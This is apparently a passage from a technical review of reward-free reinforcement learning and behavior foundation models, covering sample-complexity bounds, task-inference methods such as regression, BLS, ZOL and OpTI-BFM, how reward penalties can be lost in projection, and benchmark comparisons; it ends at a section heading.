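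If an action leads to any of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the robot tries it 10,000 times, it reaches each state about ten times. If the owner had already assigned a reward of 1 to 500 of the states and 0 to the rest, the robot would estimate the average reward with a typical error of 0.004. If the owner instead looked at the data first and rewarded only the states that happened to come up more than ten times, the robot's estimate would be about 0.13 too high, roughly 32 times the earlier error. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of tries, so reducing this error to 0.004 would take about 1,000 times as many tries, which is a factor of S, the number of states.

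The proof of the lower bound builds an environment in which the agent can't avoid this cost:

1. In one state, each action leads to one of about S end states. The probabilities are almost equal, and the agent doesn't know the small differences. A good policy for every reward on the end states requires learning these differences for every action, which takes about SA/ε² episodes.
2. About S such states form the bottom row of a binary tree. The agent can steer to any of them, but each episode tests only one. The cost rises to S²A/ε².
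3. The agent stays in its end state and collects the reward there for the rest of the episode. A small error in a probability therefore costs up to H times as much, so the agent needs H times the precision and H² times the data.
4. Ridel and Cohen let the agent wait at the top of the tree, and make the probabilities in the bottom row depend on when it arrives. A reward can then demand arrival at one particular place and time. This gives the agent about H versions of each state to learn, and adds the last factor of H.

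One S therefore counts the states the agent leaves from, and the other counts the states it may arrive in. A real robot can usually reach only a few neighbouring states in one step. If each action has at most k possible outcomes, then by the sampling argument, the extra factor should be closer to k than to S.

The factor H³ also overstates the difficulty for many robots. Two of the three factors of H arise because ε is an absolute error while returns can be as large as H. The third arises because the transition probabilities can change at every step, whereas a warehouse floor, for example, is equally slippery at step 3 and step 7. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) scaled the total reward to at most 1 and kept the probabilities fixed over time. This reduced the number of episodes needed to S²A/ε², with H appearing only in logarithms, but the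 extra factor of S remained.

### The cost of a limited set of rewards

If the owner fixes the possible rewards without looking at the data, nobody can tailor a reward to chance patterns in the data. The probability that such patterns lead the agent to a wrong conclusion about any one reward falls exponentially as the amount of data grows, so covering M rewards takes only about log M times as much data as covering one.

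*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) achieved the ideal sample complexity of SAH³/ε² for a limited hidden set of rewards, but only when ε is extremely small, because an additional term of S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε dominates for larger ε. Ridel and Cohen reduced this term to S²AH⁴/ε.

The two parts of their bound correspond to two stages. The agent first uses S²AH⁴/ε episodes to find a policy that explores well, using an artificial reward that is higher for actions it has rarely tried. It then follows that policy for SAH³/ε² episodes to estimate the transition probabilities. In the first stage, earlier methods restarted a learning algorithm many times, while this one runs a single algorithm throughout and reuses its experience.

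The episodes needed for the search can cancel the whole benefit of a limited set. The next table gives the number of episodes per action for S = 1,000 and H = 10.

| ε | One known reward | Limited hidden set | Every reward | Saving from the limited set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁸ | 1.001 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | None |
| 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 1.01 × 10¹² | 10¹³ | 9.9 times |
| 0.001 | 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 91 times |
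| 0.0001 | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ | 500 times |

At ε = 0.1, which is 1 percent of the highest possible return, searching takes 1,000 times as many episodes as estimating, and the total is no lower than the total for every reward. The saving reappears once ε is below 1/H, or 0.1, but it reaches half of its thousandfold maximum only at ε = 1/(SH), or 0.0001, where searching and estimating take the same number of episodes. That error is a thousandth of 1 percent of the highest possible return, far smaller than most owners would need.

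An agent needs far fewer episodes if its owner can write down the rewards before exploration. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the agent all M rewards at the start. In each learning episode, the agent picks one reward and follows its current policy for it, then uses the transitions it collects to improve the policies for all M rewards. After a batch of these episodes, it runs each policy it followed eight more times, uses the new data only to make a cautious estimate of the returns, and then discards that data. It gradually favours the rewards with the largest remaining gap between the cautious estimate and an optimistic one. This method needs SAH³ log M/ε² episodes. For 100 rewards at ε = 0.1, that is about 5 × 10⁸ episodes per action, compared with 10¹¹ if the rewards stay hidden during exploration.

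Chen and Zhang also prove that the amount of exploration needed must grow in proportion to log M or S, whichever is smaller. A list would therefore need around e^S rewards before it required as much exploration as covering every reward. Nobody yet knows whether an agent can avoid the search cost when the rewards are hidden.

### Comparing with relearning from fresh data

The owner could instead wait for each reward and collect fresh data for it. This takes N × SAH³/ε² episodes for N rewards, while a single round of reward-free exploration takes S²AH³/ε². The two are equal at N = S, so with 1,000 states the single round takes fewer episodes only if there are more than about 1,000 rewards. Steier describes the extra factor of S as exploration done up front and shared by later tasks.

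With a limited hidden set, the break-even point is N = 1 + SHε rewards, which is about 1,000 at ε = 0.1, 101 at ε = 0.01 and 11 at ε = 0.001. If all the rewards are known in advance, learning them together takes log N times the data for one reward instead of N times. For 100 rewards, that is about 22 times less data.

These counts favour reuse in one respect, because they are calculated as if an owner who relearns throws away all earlier data. Transitions recorded for one delivery objective will often help with the next, so relearning may continue to need less data than reuse for longer than the formulas indicate. A decision about money would also have to include computing costs and any loss in performance, which the counts leave out.

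### Why the gap closes in linear environments

A table treats every state as unrelated to all the others. A *linear Markov decision process* describes each pair of state and action by d known features, φ(s, a), and assumes that

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′),

where the agent doesn't know the weights μ(s′). If V(s′) is the value of the next state under some reward, its expected value is

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = φ(s, a)·w, where w = Σₛ′ μ(s′) V(s′).

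However many states there are, the agent needs only the d numbers in w to predict what follows.

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, found a method that covers every reward with about d²H⁵/ε² episodes when ε is small. They also proved that a single known reward can require at least d²H²/ε² episodes. Both figures grow with the square of the number of features, d, but they differ in H, a gap the researchers think better analysis could close.

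The gap closes mainly because learning to maximize a known reward takes more trials. A table is a special case with d = SA, where this takes only about d/ε² trials. Other linear environments are harder. In the example behind the proof, an action is a direction in d-dimensional space, and success is slightly more likely the closer the action points to an unknown best direction. The best direction has d coordinates, each contributing an effect of about ε/√d. Detecting one such effect takes about d/ε² trials, and an action that tests several coordinates at once divides its information among them, so detecting all d effects takes about d²/ε² trials. The agent has to test every coordinate even though it knows that success is the goal.

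Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2023) studied environments whose transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of d known models, such as one for a dry floor and one for a wet floor. In *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs*, they proved that learning the weights well enough for every reward takes about d²/ε² episodes if the total reward is at most 1, and that no method can do substantially better.

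The method of Wagenmaker and colleagues also works for rewards that are not weighted sums of the features, as long as the agent can evaluate the reward for any state and action. The features only have to describe the transitions. Successor features are more restrictive because they also have to express the reward.

### What the bounds predict for neural agents

The tabular formulas give no usable number for a real robot, because ten sensor readings with 100 levels each make 10²⁰ states and a neural network learns by generalizing between them. The linear formulas don't automatically apply either. Steier warns that using them with arbitrary deep-network features can create false confidence, because nothing guarantees that transitions and rewards are linear in those features. A builder can test this by fitting linear value functions to data from random actions and measuring how badly they violate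 their recursion on held-out data. If the errors grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate.

Even in small tabular environments, agents may need far less data than the bounds suggest. Chen and Zhang tested their algorithm on randomly generated environments with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps. For 16 rewards and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 3 million episodes, but the algorithm reached that error with 2,048. These environments were easy to explore, since every action could lead to every state. The formula was more accurate about how the required number of episodes grows with the number of rewards. Going from 4 to 128 rewards multiplied the required episodes by about 2.5, while log M grew 3.5 times. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap for a related problem, where the exact constant for typical tabular environments was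 several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound.

The omitted logarithms can also be large. Chen and Zhang's guarantee raises one to the fourth power. For 1,000 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, 100 rewards, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this factor multiplies the amount of data required by nearly 100,000. The formulas are therefore better for comparing how data requirements grow than for deciding how much data to collect.

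Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested whether earlier bounds predict when deep reinforcement learning succeeds. They computed complete tables for 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, some with tens of millions of states, and trained standard algorithms on them. The bounds correlated poorly with success. A better predictor was whether an agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest expected return, assuming it would act randomly afterwards. PPO, a widely used algorithm, solved 80 of the 104 environments with this property and only 15 of the other 51.

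This may help explain why one-step FB, which improves on the recorded behaviour only once, did well in benchmarks despite its weaker target. Laidlaw and colleagues generalized the property into the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps an agent must look ahead before random behaviour is good enough to evaluate the remaining steps. It depends on both the reward and the environment, so on the same warehouse floor one objective may need a single step of lookahead and another several. The reward-free bound is the same for both, so an owner can't use it to predict which objective will be harder for the robot.

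## Telling a trained agent its new objective

An agent trained on good data still has to receive its objective. *Task inference* turns a reward, a goal, a demonstration or a sentence into the task vector z.

### Five kinds of input

| Input | What the user supplies | How to compute z |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A formula, or ratings of stored states | Fit the rewards as a weighted sum of the features |
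| Goal | One complete state g | Take B(g) |
| Demonstration | A recording of states | Average B over the recording |
| Preferences | Pairs of recordings with the better one marked | Search for the z that best predicts the choices |
| Language | A sentence | Generate a video, match it to stored states, and treat those as a demonstration |

With a reward, the owner scores a sample of stored states and looks for the z that brings φ(s)·z as close as possible to r(s). *Ordinary least squares*, the standard form of regression, minimizes the average squared difference. The answer is

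z = C⁻¹ E[φ(s) r(s)], where C = E[φ(s) φ(s)ᵀ].

C measures how the features vary together. If they are uncorrelated and of unit size, C drops out and z is the average of r(s)B(s), as in the forward-backward (FB) method. Most agents rescale z to a fixed length, so doubling every reward has no effect. Experiments typically use 10,000 to 50,000 scored states. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) points out that the stored data may be proprietary and that judging success from a camera image can take a lot of work.

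*Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) describes a humanoid controller whose backward map takes as input only the robot's own joints, positions and velocities. A user cannot compute a z from a reward for opening a door, because the input does not include the door's angle. A single z also cannot specify an ordered sequence, such as gripping the handle and then pulling.

A goal doesn't specify how the agent should reach it. It must also be a complete state, so the user has to fill in quantities that may not matter, such as the speed on arrival. But when the objective is a single state, B(g) can work much better than regression. On 50 target poses for a simulated humanoid, B(g) succeeded 50 percent of the time, while regression on a reward for being close to the pose succeeded 14 percent.

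A demonstration can specify the objective through an imaginary reward r(s), defined as the share of the demonstration spent in state s divided by the share of the stored data in s. The average of r(s)B(s) over the stored data then equals the average of B over the demonstration, because the stored-data share cancels. In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) used pretrained policies to imitate new behaviours from a few demonstrations within seconds, often better than methods that train for hours on each behaviour.

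The average discards the order of the states. If the state leaves out the direction of travel, a trip from shelf to dock has the same average as the trip back. To follow a particular motion, the agent can recompute z at every step from the next few states of the recording. Demonstrations can also mislead the agent if they come from a different environment, such as a dry floor when the robot's own floor is wet. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) finds that standard inference is brittle here and proposes choosing a z that works across a range of plausible dynamics.

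### Preferences and language

Some people find it easier to compare two recordings than to write a reward. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, average B over each recording to get b₁ and b₂, and model the chance that a person prefers the first as

exp(z·b₁) / (exp(z·b₁) + exp(z·b₂)).

If the two products are 0.8 and 0.3, the chance is 62 percent. The agent searches for the z that makes the recorded choices most likely. With B fixed, this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

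Yang and colleagues used 2,000 preference pairs, which a program labelled by comparing the true returns. With the network frozen, the average return over four tasks was 533 for a two-legged walker and 663 for a four-legged robot. The best of five earlier preference methods, which trained a policy for each task, reached 254 and 631. The frozen network did worse at reaching the corners of a small maze, scoring 69 against the best earlier method's 338. Fitting a reward model to the preferences and then using regression gave much lower returns than using the true rewards, because the fitted rewards bunched in the middle of the range.

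Comparisons also cover only the events in the recordings, so a supervisor who never sees the robot block a fire exit cannot object to it.

Language requires the least from the user and the most from the software. *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026) finds that general-purpose text embeddings alone carry too little information about behaviour to specify a task. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, therefore go through video:

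1. A video model generates frames that show the requested behaviour.
2. An image-matching model finds the stored observation most similar to each frame, using the preceding frames to capture speed.
3. The agent averages the features of the matched states, as it would for a demonstration.

A test of RLZero used 25 prompts on four simulated bodies, and a language model judged videos of the results against a fixed baseline. RLZero won 83.2 percent of its comparisons, while GenRL, which trains a new policy for each prompt, won 76.8 percent. RLZero took about 25 seconds per prompt and GenRL took three to five hours. The time saved is the clearer result, because the win rates are close and the language model is only a substitute for human judges.

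In the video stage, the generated motion may be wrong, or the matching may rely on the background or confuse the walker's head with its legs. A user can see these errors by watching the video and the matched states before the robot moves. Sikchi and colleagues also trained a small network that maps the text embedding directly to z, which removes this check. On the walker, its win rate was 65.7 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for the full procedure. Neither version can convey "deliver quietly", because noise does not show in a silent video.

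### How a penalty disappears

Regression replaces the owner's reward with the nearest one that the features can express. The difference between the two is the *reward projection error*. Regression discards, without warning, any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with every feature.

Penalties on rare states can also disappear when the features do respond to those states. Suppose a pedestrian crossing lies between the aisles and the dock, and the owner gives a reward of 1 at the dock, 0 in the aisles and −3 on the crossing. The agent has two features: one equals 1 at the dock and on the crossing, and the other equals 1 in the aisles and on the crossing. Every reward that z can express gives the crossing the sum of the dock's and the aisles' rewards. The owner's reward does not fit this pattern, so regression can only approximate it, and the approximation depends on how often each place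 occurs in the data.

| Place | Owner's reward | Fitted reward, 2 crossing states in 1,000 | Fitted reward, equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 | 0.98 | −0.33 |
| Aisles | 0 | −0.02 | −1.33 |
| Crossing | −3 | 0.97 | −1.67 |

In the first dataset, the other 998 states are half dock and half aisle. The fitted reward is almost as high for the crossing as for the dock, so the robot would have no reason to avoid the crossing, even though the fit explains 88 percent of the variation in the rewards. With equal numbers of states from the three places, the fitted rewards for the dock and the aisles are less accurate, but the places are in the right order.

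An owner who knows about the problem can sample more crossing states or give them more weight. Raising the penalty also works in principle, but with 2 crossing states in 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 250 to rank the crossing below the aisles.

### Correcting the fit

Tu and colleagues, in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, prove a bound that explains why the order can matter more than the fit. It assumes that the selected policy is optimal for the fitted reward:

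loss ≤ (total difference in visits) × (largest reward error on any state).

The first factor measures how much the selected policy's discounted visits differ from the best policy's. The proof is that the selected policy collects at least as much of the fitted reward as any other policy, so it can lose true reward only where the fitted and true rewards differ and the two policies' visits also differ. If either factor is zero, the selected policy loses nothing, which is why the robot on the ring of 12 positions could succeed with a badly fitted reward.

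The bound is more useful as an explanation than as an estimate of the loss. At γ = 0.99, the visits of two policies can differ by up to 200 in total. The largest error in the crossing example is 3.97, so the bound allows a loss of up to 794, although no two policies could differ in return by more than 400.

Regression reduces only the reward error. Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so Tu and colleagues use a substitute: good policies usually spend more time in high-reward states, and rewards with the same ranking usually lead to similar visits. They describe this as an observation rather than a theorem. Their method, *BLS* (for "beyond least squares"), works as follows:

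1. It computes z by regression.
2. It divides the scored states into a high-reward group G and a low-reward group N.
3. It adjusts z over 500 small steps to reduce the loss below, rescaling z to unit length after each step.

log Σ_G exp(−φ(s)·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s)·z) + λ E[(φ(s)·z − φ(s)·z_regression)²]

The first term is large if a state in G has a low fitted reward, and the second is large if a state in N has a high one. The exponentials make the worst mistakes count most. The third term keeps the fitted rewards near those from regression, and λ sets how strongly it does so. The adjustment takes about a second on one graphics card.

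Tu and colleagues tested BLS on nine groups of navigation and manipulation tasks from OGBench, where the agent gets a reward only for reaching its goal.

| Features | Success with regression | Success with BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| FB | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |

Both columns used the same policies, so part of what had looked like poor pretraining was poor task inference. TD-JEPA went from well behind FB to slightly ahead of it. The gains were smaller with camera images instead of exact states. FB rose from 37.5 to 39.1 percent and TD-JEPA from 35.7 to 39.8 percent. ReLA and LoLA, the online methods that Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, scored lower on average than plain regression in the same tests.

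Longer task vectors made regression less reliable. In one maze, with HILP features and a fixed number of scored states, its success rate fell from 74.3 percent at d = 50 to 25.3 percent at d = 200 and 9.2 percent at d = 500. BLS stayed between 79 and 88 percent at every length from 25 to 1,000. The agent with 500 features could therefore solve the maze, but regression selected the wrong policy. Raising d to cover more rewards is a reason to test the inference step again.

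BLS also roughly matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals. With HILP features, the goal-conditioned agent averaged 37.7 percent, BLS 39.1 percent and regression 31.1 percent. The goal-conditioned agent was still better on some manipulation tasks. It received the goal directly, while the other two methods had to infer it from rewards.

The gains are smaller when rewards vary across all states, as they do for walking speed. Tu and colleagues put the top 5 percent of states in G and improved results on 18 of 20 simulated control tasks, raising the average return from 563 to 619. λ needs to be large for rewards of this kind and small for sparse ones. On OGBench, it ranged from 0.3 to 20 depending on the features and the type of observation, so an owner with an unfamiliar reward must choose λ without test scores as a guide.

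BLS is better suited to finding rare good states than to avoiding rare bad ones, so it would not make the owner's penalty work. The aisles and the crossing both belong in N, so the loss does not reflect that the crossing is worse. BLS would widen the gap between the dock and the crossing but still rank the crossing above the aisles.

### Weighting states by the policy's visits

In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) address the imbalance in the data more directly. They trained FB on data from a ring-shaped region, most of it near the inner edge, then gave it rewards shaped like a square, two circles and a cross. Standard inference produced smooth fitted rewards that mostly followed the dense part of the data and lost the shapes.

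Their method, ZOL, judges each candidate z by where its policy would go. FB already contains the necessary estimate, because averaging F·B over starting states and multiplying by 1 − γ gives the ratio of the policy's visits to those in the data,

w(s) = (1 − γ) E[F(s₀, a₀, z)]·B(s).

If the robot would spend 10 percent of its time on a crossing that makes up 0.2 percent of the data, w is 50 and each stored crossing state counts 50 times. ZOL estimates the policy's return as the average of w(s) times the reward, after subtracting the mean reward. It then adjusts z to raise this estimate, with penalties for extreme ratios and for moving far from the starting z. ZOL does all of this with stored data, without running the policies.

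With exact ratios, rarity would no longer matter, but in practice the ratios come from the same compressed F and B. Without the step that keeps the ratios positive, the estimate depends on the reward only through averages of r(s)B(s) and the mean reward, so it still misses any component of the reward that those averages don't capture. ZOL can still help because trained networks are imperfect, and the policy for the standard z may not have the highest predicted return.

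The measured gains are modest. Asadulaev and colleagues raised FB's average return on 16 ExORL tasks from 592.5 to 627.2, and its success rate on OGBench from 45 to 47 percent. More adjustment steps tended to worsen results slightly. When Tu and colleagues repeated the OGBench comparison on a somewhat different set of tasks, ZOL averaged 40.2 percent and regression 40.8 percent. Despite the similar averages, ZOL raised success from 7.6 to 33.5 percent in one group of manipulation tasks and lowered it in several mazes.

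### Finding the objective by acting

Sometimes nobody can score stored states. For example, a customer may recognize a good delivery only after receiving it, and last year's logs don't contain tomorrow's electricity price. The agent then has to work out z while acting, from the rewards it observes.

OpTI-BFM, the method of Rupf and colleagues, repeats four steps:

1. It estimates z by regression on the states and rewards observed so far. Call the estimate ẑ.
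2. It computes V = λI + Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ over the same states. V is large in directions of feature space that the agent has visited often, so V⁻¹ is large where it knows little.
3. It samples 128 plausible task vectors and picks the one with the highest value of ψ(s, z)·ẑ + β √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z)).
4. It follows that policy for one step, observes the reward and starts again.

Here ψ(s, z) is the policy's successor features from the current state. The first part of the score is the estimated return, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a familiar route has an estimated return of 6 and a bonus of 1, while an unfamiliar route has an estimated return of 5 and a bonus of 3. The robot tries the unfamiliar route because its total score is 8, compared with 7 for the familiar route. If the rewards there are poor, the estimate and the bonus both fall, and the robot goes back to the familiar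 route.

Rupf and colleagues prove that the total return lost over n episodes, compared with using the right z from the start, grows no faster than about d√n, ignoring logarithms. The average loss per episode therefore falls as d/√n, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. The proof assumes that:

- the successor features are exact and each policy is optimal for its own z;
- the reward is a weighted sum of the features, apart from random noise;
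- the agent can find the z with the highest score exactly;
- the features and the true z have bounded length.

The proof also covers only a version that chooses z once per episode. The version that chooses z at every step learned faster in experiments but has no proof.

In tests on 12 tasks with three simulated bodies, OpTI-BFM matched an "oracle" that used regression on 50,000 scored states. It did so within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, so it needed a tenth as many rewards. Matching the oracle does not make a policy the best possible, because the oracle has the same projection error as any other regression. The method also needs rewards that are easy to collect, such as readings from an electricity meter, because a supervisor is unlikely to rate 5,000 moments.

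The same method can track a changing reward if it gives older observations less weight. If an observation's weight shrinks by 0.1 percent per step, it halves after about 700 steps. In tests with a gradually changing target speed, the agent adapted poorly when it weighted all observations equally. When it forgot too quickly, it remained uncertain and could settle on poor behaviour. Starting with a few scored states from the training data, if available, improves the search.

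Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, propose nearly the same rule. They tested it in a grid of 81 squares with nine features and noisy rewards that the features could express. The agent found the right behaviour after about 100 to 150 observations. It skipped some corners while exploring, because visiting them would have given it no more information about the nine features. This saves time if the features can express the reward. If the reward depends on something the features leave out, nothing directs the agent to look for it, and Bagot and colleagues say their method cannot proceed. They also leave to future work a complete bound on the lost return.

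### Checking that the agent received the right objective

The owner can easily detect most of these losses before the robot moves by calculating the fitted reward φ(s)·z for any state and comparing it with the intended reward. For FB, φ is B.

1. List everything the objective depends on, and confirm that each item is in the input to the features. If the door's angle or the noise level is missing, no later step can repair it.
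2. Write down the rare states that matter most, such as the crossing, and add examples of them to the scored states if there are few.
3. Compute z and compare the fitted reward with the intended reward. Look at the highest and lowest states and the rare ones separately, since the average error can hide them. If the state includes a position, draw both rewards on a map, as Asadulaev and colleagues did for their ring.
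4. Check the order. Take pairs of states that the owner ranks differently and count how often the fitted reward agrees. In the example, this would reveal that the crossing ranks above the aisles.
5. Remove one part of the objective at a time and recompute z. If z hardly moves, the agent is ignoring that part. Setting the crossing penalty to zero in the example turns z by only 0.7 degrees.
6. Repeat the inference with another sample of states and another method, such as BLS, or B(g) if the objective is a single state. Large disagreements mean that the choice of policy depends on accidents of the sample or the method.
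7. When testing the candidate policies, start some runs near the rare states. Record parcels, battery use and crossings separately, because a high total can hide a violation.
8. Show the runs to the person who wanted the task done, and ask what is wrong with them before showing the score.

When the objective is given as preferences, demonstrations or language, there is no intended reward to compare the fitted reward with in step 3. The owner can instead list the stored states with the highest and lowest fitted rewards and check whether they make sense. For language, the owner can check the generated video and its matched states first, since an error there affects every later step.

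If step 5 shows that the agent ignores a penalty, and neither reweighting nor another method helps, the owner can enforce it outside the task vector. A separate controller can stop the robot at the crossing regardless of z, although the policy will not have planned for the stop.

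## Measuring the gap to task-specific training

After checking the task vector, the owner still has to measure how much less reward the retargeted robot earns than one trained for the task. Researchers usually express the retargeted robot's return as a percentage of a *reference score*, the return of a task-specific agent on the same task. This percentage depends heavily on which task-specific agent they choose.

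### Choosing the reference score

Suppose the robot earns a return of 510 on a new objective.

| Reference agent | Its return | Robot's score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist trained on the same stored data | 600 | 85% | What does it cost to skip training for this task? |
| Specialist trained with free interaction | 850 | 60% | What would the owner gain by letting a robot practise the task? |
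| Best known agent of any kind | 930 | 55% | How far is the robot from what is achievable? |

The first comparison holds the data fixed, so it leaves out any loss that the data causes. For example, if nobody recorded the loading ramp, the specialist fails there too and the percentage stays high. The second comparison includes that loss. The third also includes any loss caused by the training algorithm's shortcomings, since the best known agent might be a planner or a hand-written controller.

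In the break-even formula, L is the value lost compared with whatever the owner would otherwise do, so an owner who could let a robot practise should use the 60 percent figure, and one who has only old logs should use the 85 percent figure. Scores from different studies can't be compared unless they are measured against the same reference. For example, the first humanoid model's 61 percent is relative to TD3 with fresh interaction.

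A lower reference is also useful because, if the recordings contain only expert behaviour, offline training mostly copies it and largely ignores the reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains one policy on the true rewards and another on the same data with every reward set to zero. Suppose the zero-reward policy earns 300 in the warehouse. Knowing the reward then adds 300 points to the specialist's score, and the zero-shot robot gets 210 of them, or 70 percent instead of 85.

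### The first systematic test

In 2023, Touati and colleagues compared 11 methods on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. The methods were the forward-backward representation (FB) and successor features built on ten kinds of state features. Three environments each had a different body to control (a two-legged walker, a cheetah or a four-legged robot) and four tasks, such as standing, running or jumping. The fourth was a maze with 20 goals, which together counted as one task.

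All but one of the methods trained on three ExORL datasets, each collected by a different exploration algorithm (RND, APS or Proto). The remaining method could use only its own dataset, which left 403 combinations of method, task and dataset. The researchers ran each combination with ten random seeds. The agents received 10,000 states with their rewards, except in the maze, where they received the goal directly.

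The reference was offline TD3, trained on the same dataset with the task's rewards. For every task and dataset, the researchers calculated each method's score as a percentage of TD3's, then averaged over the tasks in each environment and over the environments. FB reached 81 percent overall and 85 percent on the RND data. Laplacian features came second with 74 percent, and no other method did consistently well.

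Averaging the published returns on the RND data shows how much the environments differed:

| Features | Walker | Cheetah | Four-legged robot | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 654 | 513 | 606 | 710 |
| Laplacian | 613 | 242 | 505 | 707 |
| Next-state prediction | 527 | 267 | 702 | 8 |
| Random, never trained | 258 | 230 | 685 | 9 |

A good score in the maze is evidence that a method has learned useful features, but a good score on the four-legged robot is not, because features from an untrained network beat FB there by 13 percent. Jajoo and colleagues also use random features as a baseline. On one of their cheetah tasks, walking backward, random features scored 273, FB 630 and their own method 822.

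The study's main strength is that Touati and colleagues limited their tuning. They adjusted the settings by hand on the walker with RND data, then used the same settings for every method and for all the other environments except the maze. However, all four environments were deterministic and fairly small.

### Newer benchmarks

In 2025, Bagatella and colleagues compared eight methods on 65 tasks, using both exact states and camera images as inputs. Twenty tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes the bodies used in 2023, and 45 came from OGBench's mazes and robot-arm tasks. In October 2026, *Sparse-TD-JEPA* extended TD-JEPA with a penalty that concentrates each state's task features in a few large numbers. The table gives average returns for DeepMind Control and success rates for OGBench.

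| Method | Control, states | Control, images | OGBench, states | OGBench, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 591 | 293 | 14.8% | 30.6% |
| HILP | 620 | 391 | 38.0% | 32.6% |
| FB | 648 | 456 | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| BYOL-γ | 645 | 582 | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38.0% | 41.3% |
| Sparse-TD-JEPA | 714 | not tested | 48.4% | not tested |

BYOL-γ learns its features by predicting later states in the recordings. BYOL-γ and TD-JEPA have their clearest advantage over older methods when they work from images of the simulated bodies. With exact states, the older methods were close behind until adding the sparsity penalty improved TD-JEPA in all 13 domains. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* lists the same scores for older methods as Bagatella and colleagues, so it probably compares new runs with old ones.

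Neither table includes a task-specific agent. The maximum return in DeepMind Control is 1,000, so the best average is 71 percent of the maximum. This figure isn't comparable with the 81 percent from 2023, because a task-specific agent may also score well below 1,000.

The scores also depend on who runs the test. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* notes that earlier results on these benchmarks were inconsistent, and reimplements the methods from scratch with shared settings where possible. Its FB averages 306 on the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot, compared with 693 in the tests of Bagatella and colleagues. The gap between these two FB scores is much larger than the gap between any two of the eight methods in the earlier tests, which all scored between 655 and 722 on the same three bodies. The training procedures may have differed in other ways, but an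 owner cannot count on new code to reproduce a published score.

### Tasks that zero-shot agents rarely solve

OGBench's robot-arm tasks have the lowest success rates. A low rate may mean that the zero-shot agent is poor or that the task is hard for any agent, and we can only tell which by comparing the rate with that of an agent trained specifically for the task.

Several papers report such scores. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists results for FQL, an offline algorithm that trains for one reward. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) does the same for DEAS, another such algorithm. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) introduces FAN, and *Path-Coupled Bellman Flows for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests Value Flows on images. The next table compares these algorithms'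 averages over five tasks with the best zero-shot averages from Bagatella and colleagues and *Sparse-TD-JEPA*. The comparison is rough because different teams ran the experiments.

| Tasks | Best zero-shot method | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one cube | 88.0% (HILP) | 95.8% (FQL) |
| Moving two cubes | 29.2% (HILP) | 47.8% (DEAS) |
| Handling several kinds of object | 45.4% (ICVF) | 93.4% (DEAS) |
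| Button puzzle | 22.0% (Sparse-TD-JEPA) | 99.6% (FAN) |
| Moving two cubes, from images | 3.0% (TD-JEPA) | 13.0% (Value Flows) |

In the button puzzle, pressing one of nine buttons also switches its neighbours. FAN solves it almost every time after training on stored data, so the zero-shot agents' failure is a real gap. The two-cube average combines four tasks where zero-shot agents lose a lot compared with a specialist and one where they lose little. On those four, Value Flows succeeds in 69 to 97 percent of attempts. On the other task, no method in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* exceeds 11 percent, and the best result in *Q-Flow* (2026) is 21 percent.

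Moving two cubes from images is also hard for agents trained specifically on each task. Value Flows scores 35 percent on the first task and 2 to 13 percent on the others. On the button puzzle from images, the best zero-shot average is 2.6 percent, but in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), an agent trained to reach goals solves one of the tasks 85 percent of the time. Ten of the 13 goal-reaching methods in that comparison score 8 percent or less on the same task, so a researcher who had tried only those might have concluded that it was impossible.

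### What an average hides

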